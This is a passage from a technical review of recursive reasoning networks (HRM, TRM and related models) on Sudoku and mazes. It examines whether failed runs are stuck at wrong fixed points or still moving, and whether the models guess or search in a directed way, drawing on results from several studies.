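In the MLP version, however, 12% of the persistent states absorbed the disturbance, and in the attention version, 30% of the persistent runs had a gain below 1 along their direction of travel at segment 512. Some of these may really be stuck. So may the failed Sudoku run that Shi and colleagues describe, which had almost stopped moving.

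This sensitivity may affect scores. The second attention checkpoint solved 531 of the 1,000 puzzles by segment 16 in one evaluation and 521 in another, which used a specified routine for computing attention. Different routines round numbers slightly differently, and in a chaotic run that could determine whether the model finds the solution before the limit.

### Why solved runs can survive a worst-case gain of 27

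The worst-case gain was above 1 at every state that Krishna and colleagues examined, including those of puzzles that TRM had solved hundreds of segments earlier. In those states, some disturbance grows about 27-fold in a single segment, but the model keeps its solution. A small matrix shows how this is possible:

```
A  =  | 0.5   10  |
      |  0    0.5 |
```

Suppose the state has just two numbers, and each segment multiplies any disturbance by A. A disturbance of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0) and keeps halving. A disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), about ten times larger, because the second number feeds strongly into the first. But the first number doesn't feed back into the second, and each of them halves on its own, so the supply soon runs out:

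| Segments after the disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the disturbance | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.005 |

The worst-case gain applies only to the first segment, so it can be large even at a stable fixed point. Mathematicians call matrices that can behave this way "non-normal".

The matrix is only an illustration. Krishna and colleagues mention non-normal growth as a possibility but did not test whether it occurs in TRM. Some of their results resemble the example. The direction that grows fastest lies almost entirely in z_H, and most of the resulting growth appears in z_L, so z_H feeds strongly into z_L. In solved runs of the attention version, a disturbance along this direction grew 24-fold in one segment but had shrunk to a tenth of its original size after 16 segments.

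The MLP version fits less well, because the disturbance grew 6.6-fold and was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 segments, although results varied widely between states. This version never lost a solution in 512 segments, so the disturbance may die away later, or it may persist in a part of the state that doesn't affect the grid. A longer measurement would be needed to find out.

### A solver that can look stuck but never is

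Physicists had seen chaotic Sudoku solving long before HRM. In *The Chaos Within Sudoku*, Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012) studied a solver they had designed by hand as a set of differential equations. It has a variable between −1 and 1 for each digit that could go in each open cell, and a weight for each rule of the puzzle. A rule's weight grows exponentially while the current state breaks that rule. If the state gets stuck at a point that is not a solution, the weights of the broken rules grow until they push it out. The solver therefore has no permanent traps, and it finds the solution from almost any starting point.

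It can still take a very long time. On easy puzzles the variables settle quickly, while on hard ones they fluctuate irregularly before suddenly reaching the solution. This is called transient chaos, because the irregular motion eventually ends. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai started the solver from over 10,000 random points per puzzle and measured the share p(t) of runs still unsolved at time t:

```
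p(t)  ≈  e^(−κt)          κ is the escape rate
η     =  −log₁₀ κ         their scale of difficulty
```

Puzzles that a Sudoku website labelled easy had an average η of about 0.8, so the number of unsolved runs halves roughly every 4.5 units of time. The hardest puzzle tested, known as Platinum Blonde, had an η of about 3.6, so halving takes around 2,700 units.

So a long unsuccessful run is not necessarily trapped. TRM's overall rate of solving falls over time, but this would also happen if puzzles had different escape rates. Still, TRM has no growing weights to push it out of a wrong answer, so it may never escape.

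Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai also coloured a map of starting points by the digit the solver favoured in one cell at a given moment. The map had a few plain regions for an easy puzzle but a fractal-like pattern for a hard one, where neighbouring starting points could lead to different digits.

### Fractal maps in trained models

Lai and colleagues made similar maps of trained networks. They plotted how many loops the network needed from each starting state, using a grid of 200 × 200 points along two random directions in the hidden space. The maps are smooth for easy problems but become fractal for hard ones, so zooming in keeps revealing fine detail, although in some models the detail thins out at smaller scales.

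| Problem | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | Equilibrium Reasoners and FPRM |
| Mazes | FPRM and Equilibrium Reasoners |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | Parcae, a looped language model, and a small looped Transformer |
| ARC-AGI-1 | TRM |

TRM appears only on ARC-AGI-1, not on Sudoku, and HRM does not appear at all.

To compare many puzzles, Lai and colleagues divided each map into small boxes and measured how much solving times varied within each box. This measure, the basin entropy, rises with the average number of loops. Part of that link may be automatic, because solving times can't vary much on a map where every run finishes within two loops. Lai and colleagues found similar results with other measures of how irregular the maps are.

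They attribute the delays to saddle points. In Sudoku, they place these at the nearly correct grids that slow runs pass through, and in mazes, at dead ends. A run can stay near a saddle for a long time. If a state comes within a thousandth of a unit of a saddle, and its distance from the saddle then grows by 20% per segment, it takes about 38 segments to get one unit away. A 16-segment run would end with the state barely moving, at a wrong answer.

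Slow movement past a single saddle doesn't quite explain the Sudokus that TRM solves late, because z_L keeps changing by large amounts until the model finds the solution. The state may be moving irregularly among many saddles, which would match both the constant motion and the sensitivity to small disturbances. Nobody has located such saddles in TRM on Sudoku.

Lai and colleagues left a map out of their statistics if fewer than 90% of its starting points reached the model's final answer, or if more than 1% were still changing at the limit. That makes sense for studying delays, but it removes the cases in which many runs end at different answers or don't end, so the statistics can't show how often a model becomes permanently stuck.

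A smaller experiment suggests how permanent and temporary traps might be related. Lai and colleagues trained a looped Transformer to solve systems of eight equations in which each unknown is 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points with wrong answers, and each run went smoothly to a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, these fixed points lost their stability and became saddles. Accuracy rose abruptly, and runs began to take long detours past the old wrong answers before reaching the right one.

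If puzzle models develop in the same way, a weaker one could get permanently stuck where a stronger one would only need more steps. HRM solves fewer Sudokus than TRM, so this might explain why the two seem to fail differently. This is a guess, because the experiment used a different kind of problem and a much smaller model.

### Models that settle on wrong answers

Some models clearly do settle on a wrong answer. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) built small versions of several recursive designs and trained them on 800 examples per difficulty level, without adding altered copies of those examples. They estimated each model's leading Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which small disturbances grow. A disturbance is multiplied by about e^λ per step, so a negative exponent means it dies away.

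Their TRM-style network on ARC tasks had an exponent of −0.21, so disturbances shrank by about a fifth per step on average. By this measure it settles well, but it solved only 1.3% of the tasks. Its worst-case gain in a single step was between 30 and 60, similar to the gain Krishna and colleagues' attention version had on the Sudokus it solved. Disturbances can therefore grow sharply in one step and shrink over many whether the final answer is right or wrong.

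This network had barely learned its task, whereas the released TRM solves about 40% of ARC-AGI-1. The result shows that a network can settle without being right, but not how often a well-trained TRM does so.

A Sudoku experiment by Viakhirev and colleagues is more informative because its networks did learn their training puzzles. The researchers added a penalty during training for any movement of the state in the last step, then tested the networks on Sudokus with more blanks than those in training. Without the penalty, disturbances grew, and the network solved 3% of the harder puzzles. With a light penalty, the network settled and solved 34%. With a penalty 20 times as heavy, it settled much more firmly. It still solved its training puzzles perfectly but solved none of the harder ones, so training can evidently make a network settle too soon.

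Viakhirev and colleagues also give a condition under which an answer is final:

```
R  =  total length of all the steps still to come
μ  =  distance the state can move in any direction
      without changing the decoded grid

if R < μ, the decoded grid will never change again
```

Suppose the next step has length 1 and each later step is half as long as the one before. The steps then add up to 2, so the answer, right or wrong, is final if the state can move more than 2 units without changing the grid. A grid that has stayed the same for many segments is poor evidence on its own that a run is stuck, because if the steps are not shrinking, the state could still be moving steadily toward the point where a digit flips.

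### When wrong runs never come to rest

In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) made a similar check on the released Equilibrium Reasoners, using much longer runs. They called a run settled if the part of z_H that covers the grid changed by less than 5% in each of the last 64 steps.

| Equilibrium Reasoners | Sudoku-Extreme, 1,024 steps | Maze-Unique, 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
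| Runs that settled | 95.9% | 85.3% |
| Settled runs with a steady correct answer | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Settled runs with a steady wrong answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsettled runs whose answer was still changing | 96.4% | 83.0% |

On Sudoku, the state was still changing after 1,024 steps in essentially every failed run. On mazes, a few runs settled on a wrong route, but far more kept changing their answer. In one example, the state cycled through the correct route and wrong ones. Such a run is stuck in the sense that more steps will only repeat the cycle, even though its state never settles and it sometimes gives the right answer.

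Inui and colleagues also tried averaging the model's outputs over the whole run, after retraining only the output layer. On mazes, this raised the share of unsettled runs with a steady correct answer from 16.3% to 51.7%. On Sudoku, the share stayed below 4%, and most unsettled runs gave a steady wrong answer. Unsettled runs apparently spend much of their time near the correct solution on mazes, but not on Sudoku.

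Training Equilibrium Reasoners with random starts and noise should remove weak traps. HRM trains with neither, so we can't assume that its failed runs also wander.

### Is HRM trapped?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM can reach a spurious fixed point and remain there "for a while or forever". This seems to conflict with the long TRM runs, in which most failures at segment 16 are temporary and most of the lasting ones never settle. Any of several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement.

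They examined different models. HRM has two networks where TRM has one, is trained with a cruder gradient, and solves fewer puzzles. Wrong answers that are only saddles in TRM could be true attractors in HRM.

The length of the runs matters at least as much. Ren and Liu's evidence comes mostly from runs within HRM's usual limit, and Rodrigues and Kang also stopped HRM at 16 segments. If Krishna and colleagues had stopped there, they would have had little reason to separate the 283 late puzzles from the 125 persistent ones, since the state was moving about equally fast in both. There is good evidence that HRM can get stuck for a while, because some of its runs stay near a wrong answer and then escape. Showing that a run is stuck forever would require either much longer runs or proof that the state has stopped at a stable point.

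Ren and Liu relied on two-dimensional plots, which can miss movement, while Krishna and colleagues measured steps and gains in the full state. Ren and Liu's examples also include failed runs that wander or oscillate, so they do not claim that every failed run is trapped.

On current evidence, most of TRM's Sudoku failures at segment 16 are unfinished runs, but most of its maze failures are not. The question is open for HRM because no published study appears to have run the original model for hundreds of segments.

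That experiment would take fairly little compute. The extended analysis of each TRM checkpoint took about an hour and a half on one GPU. Researchers could take the released HRM, give it the same 1,000 Sudokus and continue each run to at least 512 segments. They would have to make sure the program doesn't reset the states at segment 16, as TRM's code does unless one raises the limit. For each puzzle still unsolved, they could measure the step length in the full state, check whether the state had returned to an earlier value, and add a very small disturbance.

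If the steps shrink towards zero at a wrong grid and the disturbance dies away, HRM is stuck at a spurious fixed point. If the state keeps returning to the same values, HRM is stuck in a loop. If HRM solves many of the puzzles between segments 17 and 512, its failures, like TRM's, come largely from stopping too early. Runs whose state is still changing and still sensitive to disturbance at the end would remain undecided, as TRM's 125 persistent puzzles are now.

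## Are the models guessing?

On a hard Sudoku, HRM and TRM often produce several wrong grids before the right one. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning. They mean that a run stays at the first fixed point it reaches, whether or not the grid there is correct. They also describe the segments within a run as repeated attempts to hit on a plausible state, and write that HRM "does not really strategize its search".

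Part of their case comes from the long plateaus in single runs, though these could hide useful progress. The rest comes from giving HRM more attempts at each puzzle. They reason that extra attempts help a guesser a great deal but help a careful solver less.

### More attempts at each puzzle

HRM is deterministic, so a second run on the same puzzle repeats the first. Ren and Liu tried disturbing the hidden state directly. This solved some additional puzzles but usually made the run unstable, so they varied the puzzle and the network instead.

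They varied the puzzle by relabelling its digits, for example by swapping the 1s and 7s. They ran HRM on nine relabelled copies and translated the answers back to the original digits. They also varied the network, using ten checkpoints saved about 1,000 training steps apart in the second half of one training run.

A run counts as a failure if the halting head hasn't stopped it by the segment limit. The final answer is the most common grid among the other runs.

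| Runs on Sudoku-Extreme | Standard training | Training that includes partly solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled copies | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Checkpoints and relabelled copies | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu call the full combination Augmented HRM. If every checkpoint runs every version of a puzzle, Augmented HRM makes roughly a hundred attempts at each puzzle. Training on partly solved puzzles adds 4.9 points to a single run but 11.5 to the full combination.

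The gain from relabelling is surprising, because HRM's training set already contains relabelled puzzles and the names of the digits do not affect the logic. But HRM learns a separate vector for each digit and has evidently not learned to treat the digits as interchangeable, so whether it solves a puzzle depends partly on which symbols appear in it.

On mazes, the pattern is reversed. Using ten checkpoints raises the score from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and goal raises it only to 76.7%. Using both raises it to 93.3%. But about 92% of HRM's paths were already valid, so the vote may often be selecting the answer key's route over another valid one.

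### Are ten attempts ten separate chances?

Suppose HRM had an independent 55% chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

```
1 − 0.45^10  ≈  99.97%
```

The relabelled copies reached only 73.2%, which suggests that failures cluster on particular puzzles. But a vote can miss a correct answer that some runs found, so the comparison with independent attempts depends on the voting rule. If the right grid had to win more than half of ten runs, a vote over independent attempts would succeed only about 50% of the time.

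Ren and Liu's vote is much easier for the correct grid to win, because it counts only runs that halt. Wrong grids can also differ in many ways, so two correct grids will often be enough. Ten independent attempts would produce at least two correct grids 99.5% of the time. Unless HRM often halts on the same wrong grid, the vote can't explain most of the gap.

Clustering explains it. If HRM always solved half the puzzles and had a one-in-ten chance per attempt on each of the others, its average would still be 55%, but ten attempts would solve only 83% of puzzles, even with perfect selection.

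*Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026) allows a check on TRM that doesn't depend on a vote. Corbett, Sood and colleagues ran TRM 16 times on each puzzle, adding random noise at every update. They recorded how often at least one of the 16 answers was right and how often different selection rules picked a right answer. The last row below shows how often at least one of 16 independent attempts would be right if every puzzle had the first row's chance of being solved.

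| TRM with noise | Sudoku test puzzles | Sudokus that ordinary TRM fails | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 84.3% | 35.7% | 85.2% |
| Most common of 16 answers | 96.8% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| Answer the halting head rates highest | 98.1% | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| At least one of 16 answers right | 98.1% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| Same, if attempts were independent | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The failures do cluster. All 16 noisy runs fail on 11.6% of the Sudokus that ordinary TRM gets wrong, compared with the 0.1% we would expect if the runs were independent. But a single noisy run solves more than a third of the Sudokus that ordinary TRM gets wrong. Many of the failures therefore depend on the path the run took, and the network can solve the puzzle from a slightly different one.

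In *Speed is Confidence*, Dillon (2026) found something similar with relabelled digits. TRM failed 2,037 puzzles but solved 1,820 of them (89%) in at least one of eight relabelled versions. The number of failures is uncertain because Dillon also reports 85.5% accuracy on 38,400 test puzzles, which would leave about 5,600 failures.

### Other ways to vary a run

Several later methods build variety into the model's own computation. The simplest is Probabilistic TRM, in which Sghaier and colleagues add random noise to an already trained TRM's hidden state at every segment. They run the model up to 100 times and keep the answer that the halting head rates most likely to be correct. On one pencil puzzle that ordinary TRM failed to solve, eight of 100 noisy runs found the solution and the rest stayed stuck. Only one of the first 25 runs succeeded, and none of the first five.

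Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, train a model called GRAM to produce its own randomness. At each high-level update it computes the usual new state u and adds a random nudge:

```
z_H  =  u + ε          ε drawn from a normal distribution with
                       mean μ(u) and spread σ(u)
```

The network learns both the average direction μ and the spread σ. During training, the nudges come from a component that also receives the solution, and the model learns to imitate them without seeing the solution. A single GRAM run solves 86.6% of Sudoku-Extreme, a vote among five runs solves 93.6%, and a vote among 20 solves 96.1%. Giving ordinary TRM 20 random starting states and a vote raises its score from 83.6% to 91.2%.

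Corbett and colleagues' full method also weights the 16 runs by the halting head's output as they proceed. When a few runs hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops those with the least weight.

Dillon runs each of three separately trained TRMs on four rotated versions of a puzzle and uses the answer from the first of the 12 runs to halt. This solves 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 91.5% when Dillon averages the 12 runs' probabilities, and takes about a tenth as many segments.

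| Source of variety | Runs | How the answer is chosen | Sudoku-Extreme, one run → all runs | Maze-Hard, one run → all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at every segment | 100 | Halting head | 87.3% → 98.75% | 83.8% → 84.5% |
| Learned nudges | 20 | Vote | 86.6% → 96.1% | Not reported |
| Noise, with weak runs dropped | 16 | Halting head | 85.9% → 98.0% | 86.6% → 85.6% |
| Three networks and four rotations | 12 | First to halt | 85.0% → 97.2% | Not reported |

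The first row's Sudoku runs lasted 64 segments instead of 16, so some of that gain comes from running longer.

On mazes, the difficulty is choosing the right answer from many runs. Sghaier and colleagues made 100 runs on each maze. At least one run matched the answer key in 95.7% of mazes, but the run chosen by the halting head matched in only 84.5%. When they accepted any shortest route, these figures rose to 98.0% and 91.3%, and ordinary TRM scored 90.8%. Corbett and colleagues found that the head gives good and bad maze runs nearly the same score.

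### Why quick answers tend to be right

In Dillon's test, at least one of the 12 runs halted after the first segment on 86.3% of puzzles, and the answer was right on 99.2% of those puzzles. When no run halted until the eighth segment or later, accuracy fell to 78%. Dillon attributes this to quick runs having found a path without contradictions.

Difficulty probably accounts for some of this. On puzzles that the network rarely solves, a larger share of the halts will be false alarms, even if the head makes false alarms at the same rate on all puzzles. The comparison with averaging is better evidence, because both methods use the same 12 runs on the same puzzles. But the advantage may come from using the halting head at all rather than from its timing. Choosing the run with the highest final halting score would be a useful control.

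Dillon also trained a single network to do as well as the group. During training it carries four low-level states, and only the one that leads to the best answer affects the weights. At test time it solves 96.9% of puzzles with one state and one run. It trained for more than four times as many steps as the baseline, which solves 85.5%, so the competition between states may not explain the whole gain. Still, this kind of network can evidently match in one attempt the accuracy that ordinary TRM reaches with many.

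### Why retries cannot settle the question

A program that searches systematically can also benefit from extra attempts. *G-RRM* (2026), which uses recursive networks to guide conventional solvers, describes backtracking on Sudoku as complete, meaning that with enough time it always finds a solution if one exists. If the search has to stop after a fixed number of steps, it loses that guarantee, and its success depends on the order in which it tries options.

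Relabelling a puzzle's digits can change how soon a solver tries the right one. Suppose a backtracking program tries the digits from 1 to 9, and the first cell it fills should contain a 9. It may have to explore eight dead ends first. If we swap the 9s with the 1s, it makes the right choice immediately. With a tight limit on steps, it could fail the original puzzle and solve the relabelled one, although it searches just as systematically in both cases.

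Designers of conventional solvers use this effect deliberately. Dillon compares the first-to-halt rule with algorithm portfolios, which run several solvers in parallel and take the answer from the first to finish. So the jump from 55.0% to 73.2% shows that HRM's success depends on incidental features of its starting conditions, but it doesn't show that HRM guesses.

Comparing many fresh runs with one long run is a little more informative. A search that keeps a useful record of its failures should benefit from continuing, because a fresh run starts without that record. On a set of pencil puzzles, Sghaier and colleagues' network solved 81.2% in a standard run and 83.4% in a run of 1,600 segments. It solved 94.6% in 100 noisy runs of 16 segments, which took the same amount of computation as the long run. This suggests that the late part of a failed run gains little from the early part. But conventional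 solvers may also do better by restarting if an early mistake has led them into a very large dead end.

The difference is much smaller on Sudoku-Extreme. In tests by Shi and colleagues, TRM solved 98.1% of the puzzles with one very long run per puzzle and 98.3% with many noisy runs.

### How much work one attempt does

A blind guess would almost never solve one of these puzzles. With 55 blank cells and nine possible digits in each, there are about 3 × 10^52 ways to fill the grid. Even if the clues left only two options per cell, there would be about 4 × 10^16 ways. HRM solves more than half of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in a single run of 16 segments, so a successful run must make the digits fit together mostly by computation rather than luck.

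Sghaier and colleagues' control experiment supports this. They sampled 25 complete grids per puzzle from TRM's final probabilities, one cell at a time. At least one grid was right for 89.0% of puzzles, barely more than the 88.9% that ordinary decoding solved. When they instead added noise to the hidden state and ran the network 25 times, at least one run was right for 98.4% of puzzles. Sampling other likely digits at the end therefore finds almost none of the extra solutions, which appear when the network repeats its computation from a different state.

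GRAM can even produce valid grids from an empty board. It fills every cell in its first step and then corrects the mistakes. Baek and colleagues report that 99.05% of its finished boards obeyed all the rules, and that no two in a sample of 100,000 were the same.

Dillon reports that 94.5% of all cells were correct and 85.5% of puzzles were solved, which means the failed grids had about 31 wrong cells on average. Rodrigues and Kang's recurrent networks had almost the same number. Dillon also writes that failed grids typically contain only one to three wrong cells, but the paper's own averages imply far more. One more correction therefore wouldn't fix a typical failure.

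The models also behave differently after reaching right answers than after reaching wrong ones. Sghaier and colleagues trained TRM to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Of the runs that reached a valid arrangement, 98.2% kept it exactly, despite new noise at every segment. A model that kept its first complete answer would keep wrong arrangements just as consistently. Most of TRM's unsolved Sudokus keep changing, so the idea that a run settles on its first fixed point fits TRM less well than it fits some of Ren and Liu's HRM examples.

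### Does directing the attempts help?

Attempts to guide the hidden state from outside have so far added little on Sudoku, though such guidance might help if the models lack direction. Sghaier and colleagues pushed each run towards states that the halting head scored higher, but random noise of the same size alone did equally well. Corbett and colleagues gained nothing by dropping weak runs along the way, since leaving 16 noisy runs undisturbed and choosing the best at the end worked at least as well.

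Tests of GRAM's learned nudges gave a similar result. A version that kept the nudges' randomness but removed their learned direction scored 96.0% on Sudoku, compared with 96.1% for the full model. On 8×8 queens puzzles, removing the direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 62.1%. Direction may matter there because the puzzles can have several solutions and the model has to settle on one.

Searching over the puzzle's input works better. Shi and colleagues first run TRM normally. If it fails, a program finds the cells where the network is least certain, writes a different digit into one of them and restarts the network. The program gives priority to attempts whose answers keep both the written digit and the original clues, and adds further guesses to the best of these. If this fails too, it tries equivalent versions of the puzzle.

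This method solves 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme without a program that checks answers against the rules. It makes about 92% fewer errors than the best alternative using similar computation. It solves 99.1% of mazes, compared with 91.8% for noisy runs. The outside program stores the hypotheses and selects which to extend, as a conventional search would. The large gain suggests that TRM does not already do this effectively by itself, though TRM may still do a weaker form of it.

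Restarting from the beginning also matters. When Shi and colleagues added random noise to states from failed Sudoku runs and let the network continue, it solved none of the puzzles at any noise level they tried. It solved many when they added noise to the initial state instead. In a more detailed test, the chance of recovery fell sharply after only two recursion steps.

### What would count as directed search

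A search is directed if the result of one attempt affects what the solver tries next in a way that makes success more likely. In its mildest form, the model would change digits that break a rule more often than digits that don't. HRM's states may contain the information needed for this, since rule violations can be partly decoded from them with probes.

A stronger sign would be that the model avoids combinations of digits it has already rejected. Testing this would have to involve measuring how often grids, or groups of wrong digits, repeat, and comparing that with a process that repairs conflicts but has no memory. Counting repeated hidden states wouldn't work, because a run that isn't in a loop never returns to exactly the same pair of hidden states, whether or not the model remembers its failures.

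The most convincing evidence would come from changing any record the model keeps of failed digits. If researchers could find where a model stores the fact that a 4 has failed in some cell, they could insert the same information about a 7. A model that uses such records should then avoid putting a 7 in that cell, even though it has never tried one there.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run any of these tests on HRM or TRM. Inui and colleagues give an example of a related model, an Equilibrium Reasoner, cycling through maze routes. In that run, the model returns to answers it has already left instead of avoiding them.

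The closest published test concerns a different kind of model, which answers multiple-choice questions by updating a hidden state. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reversal when the model favours one answer for at least three steps, then favours another for at least three steps and ends with it. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper concludes that the model corrects its errors in a directed way.

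That conclusion needs a better baseline, such as how often the model starts with the most similar option and keeps it. A model may start with that option just because it is similar, and it would then be the option most often abandoned, whatever caused the change. Only 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer.

Harder puzzles should take longer under both accounts, so solving time doesn't settle the question either. A directed search has more to explore, and a guesser is less likely to succeed on each attempt. The measured correlations between solving time and difficulty also vary. Dillon found a correlation of 0.73 between TRM's halting time and the work a backtracking solver does. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) tested two other looped models on 42,023 Sudokus and found rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.20 with the number of backtracks. In Krishna and colleagues'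 TRM runs, the correlation was slightly negative, but those runs used only very hard puzzles, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations.

Dillon goes further and argues that TRM cannot backtrack, because a conventional solver needs trial and error to finish the 217 puzzles that TRM failed in all eight relabelled versions. But tdoku also has to backtrack many times on puzzles that TRM solves, so the need for trial and error doesn't distinguish the failures. Dillon also observes, perhaps more usefully, that the clues immediately settle an average of only 3.1 cells in the 217 puzzles, compared with 12.3 in solved puzzles. TRM may therefore depend on having enough easy deductions to start from.
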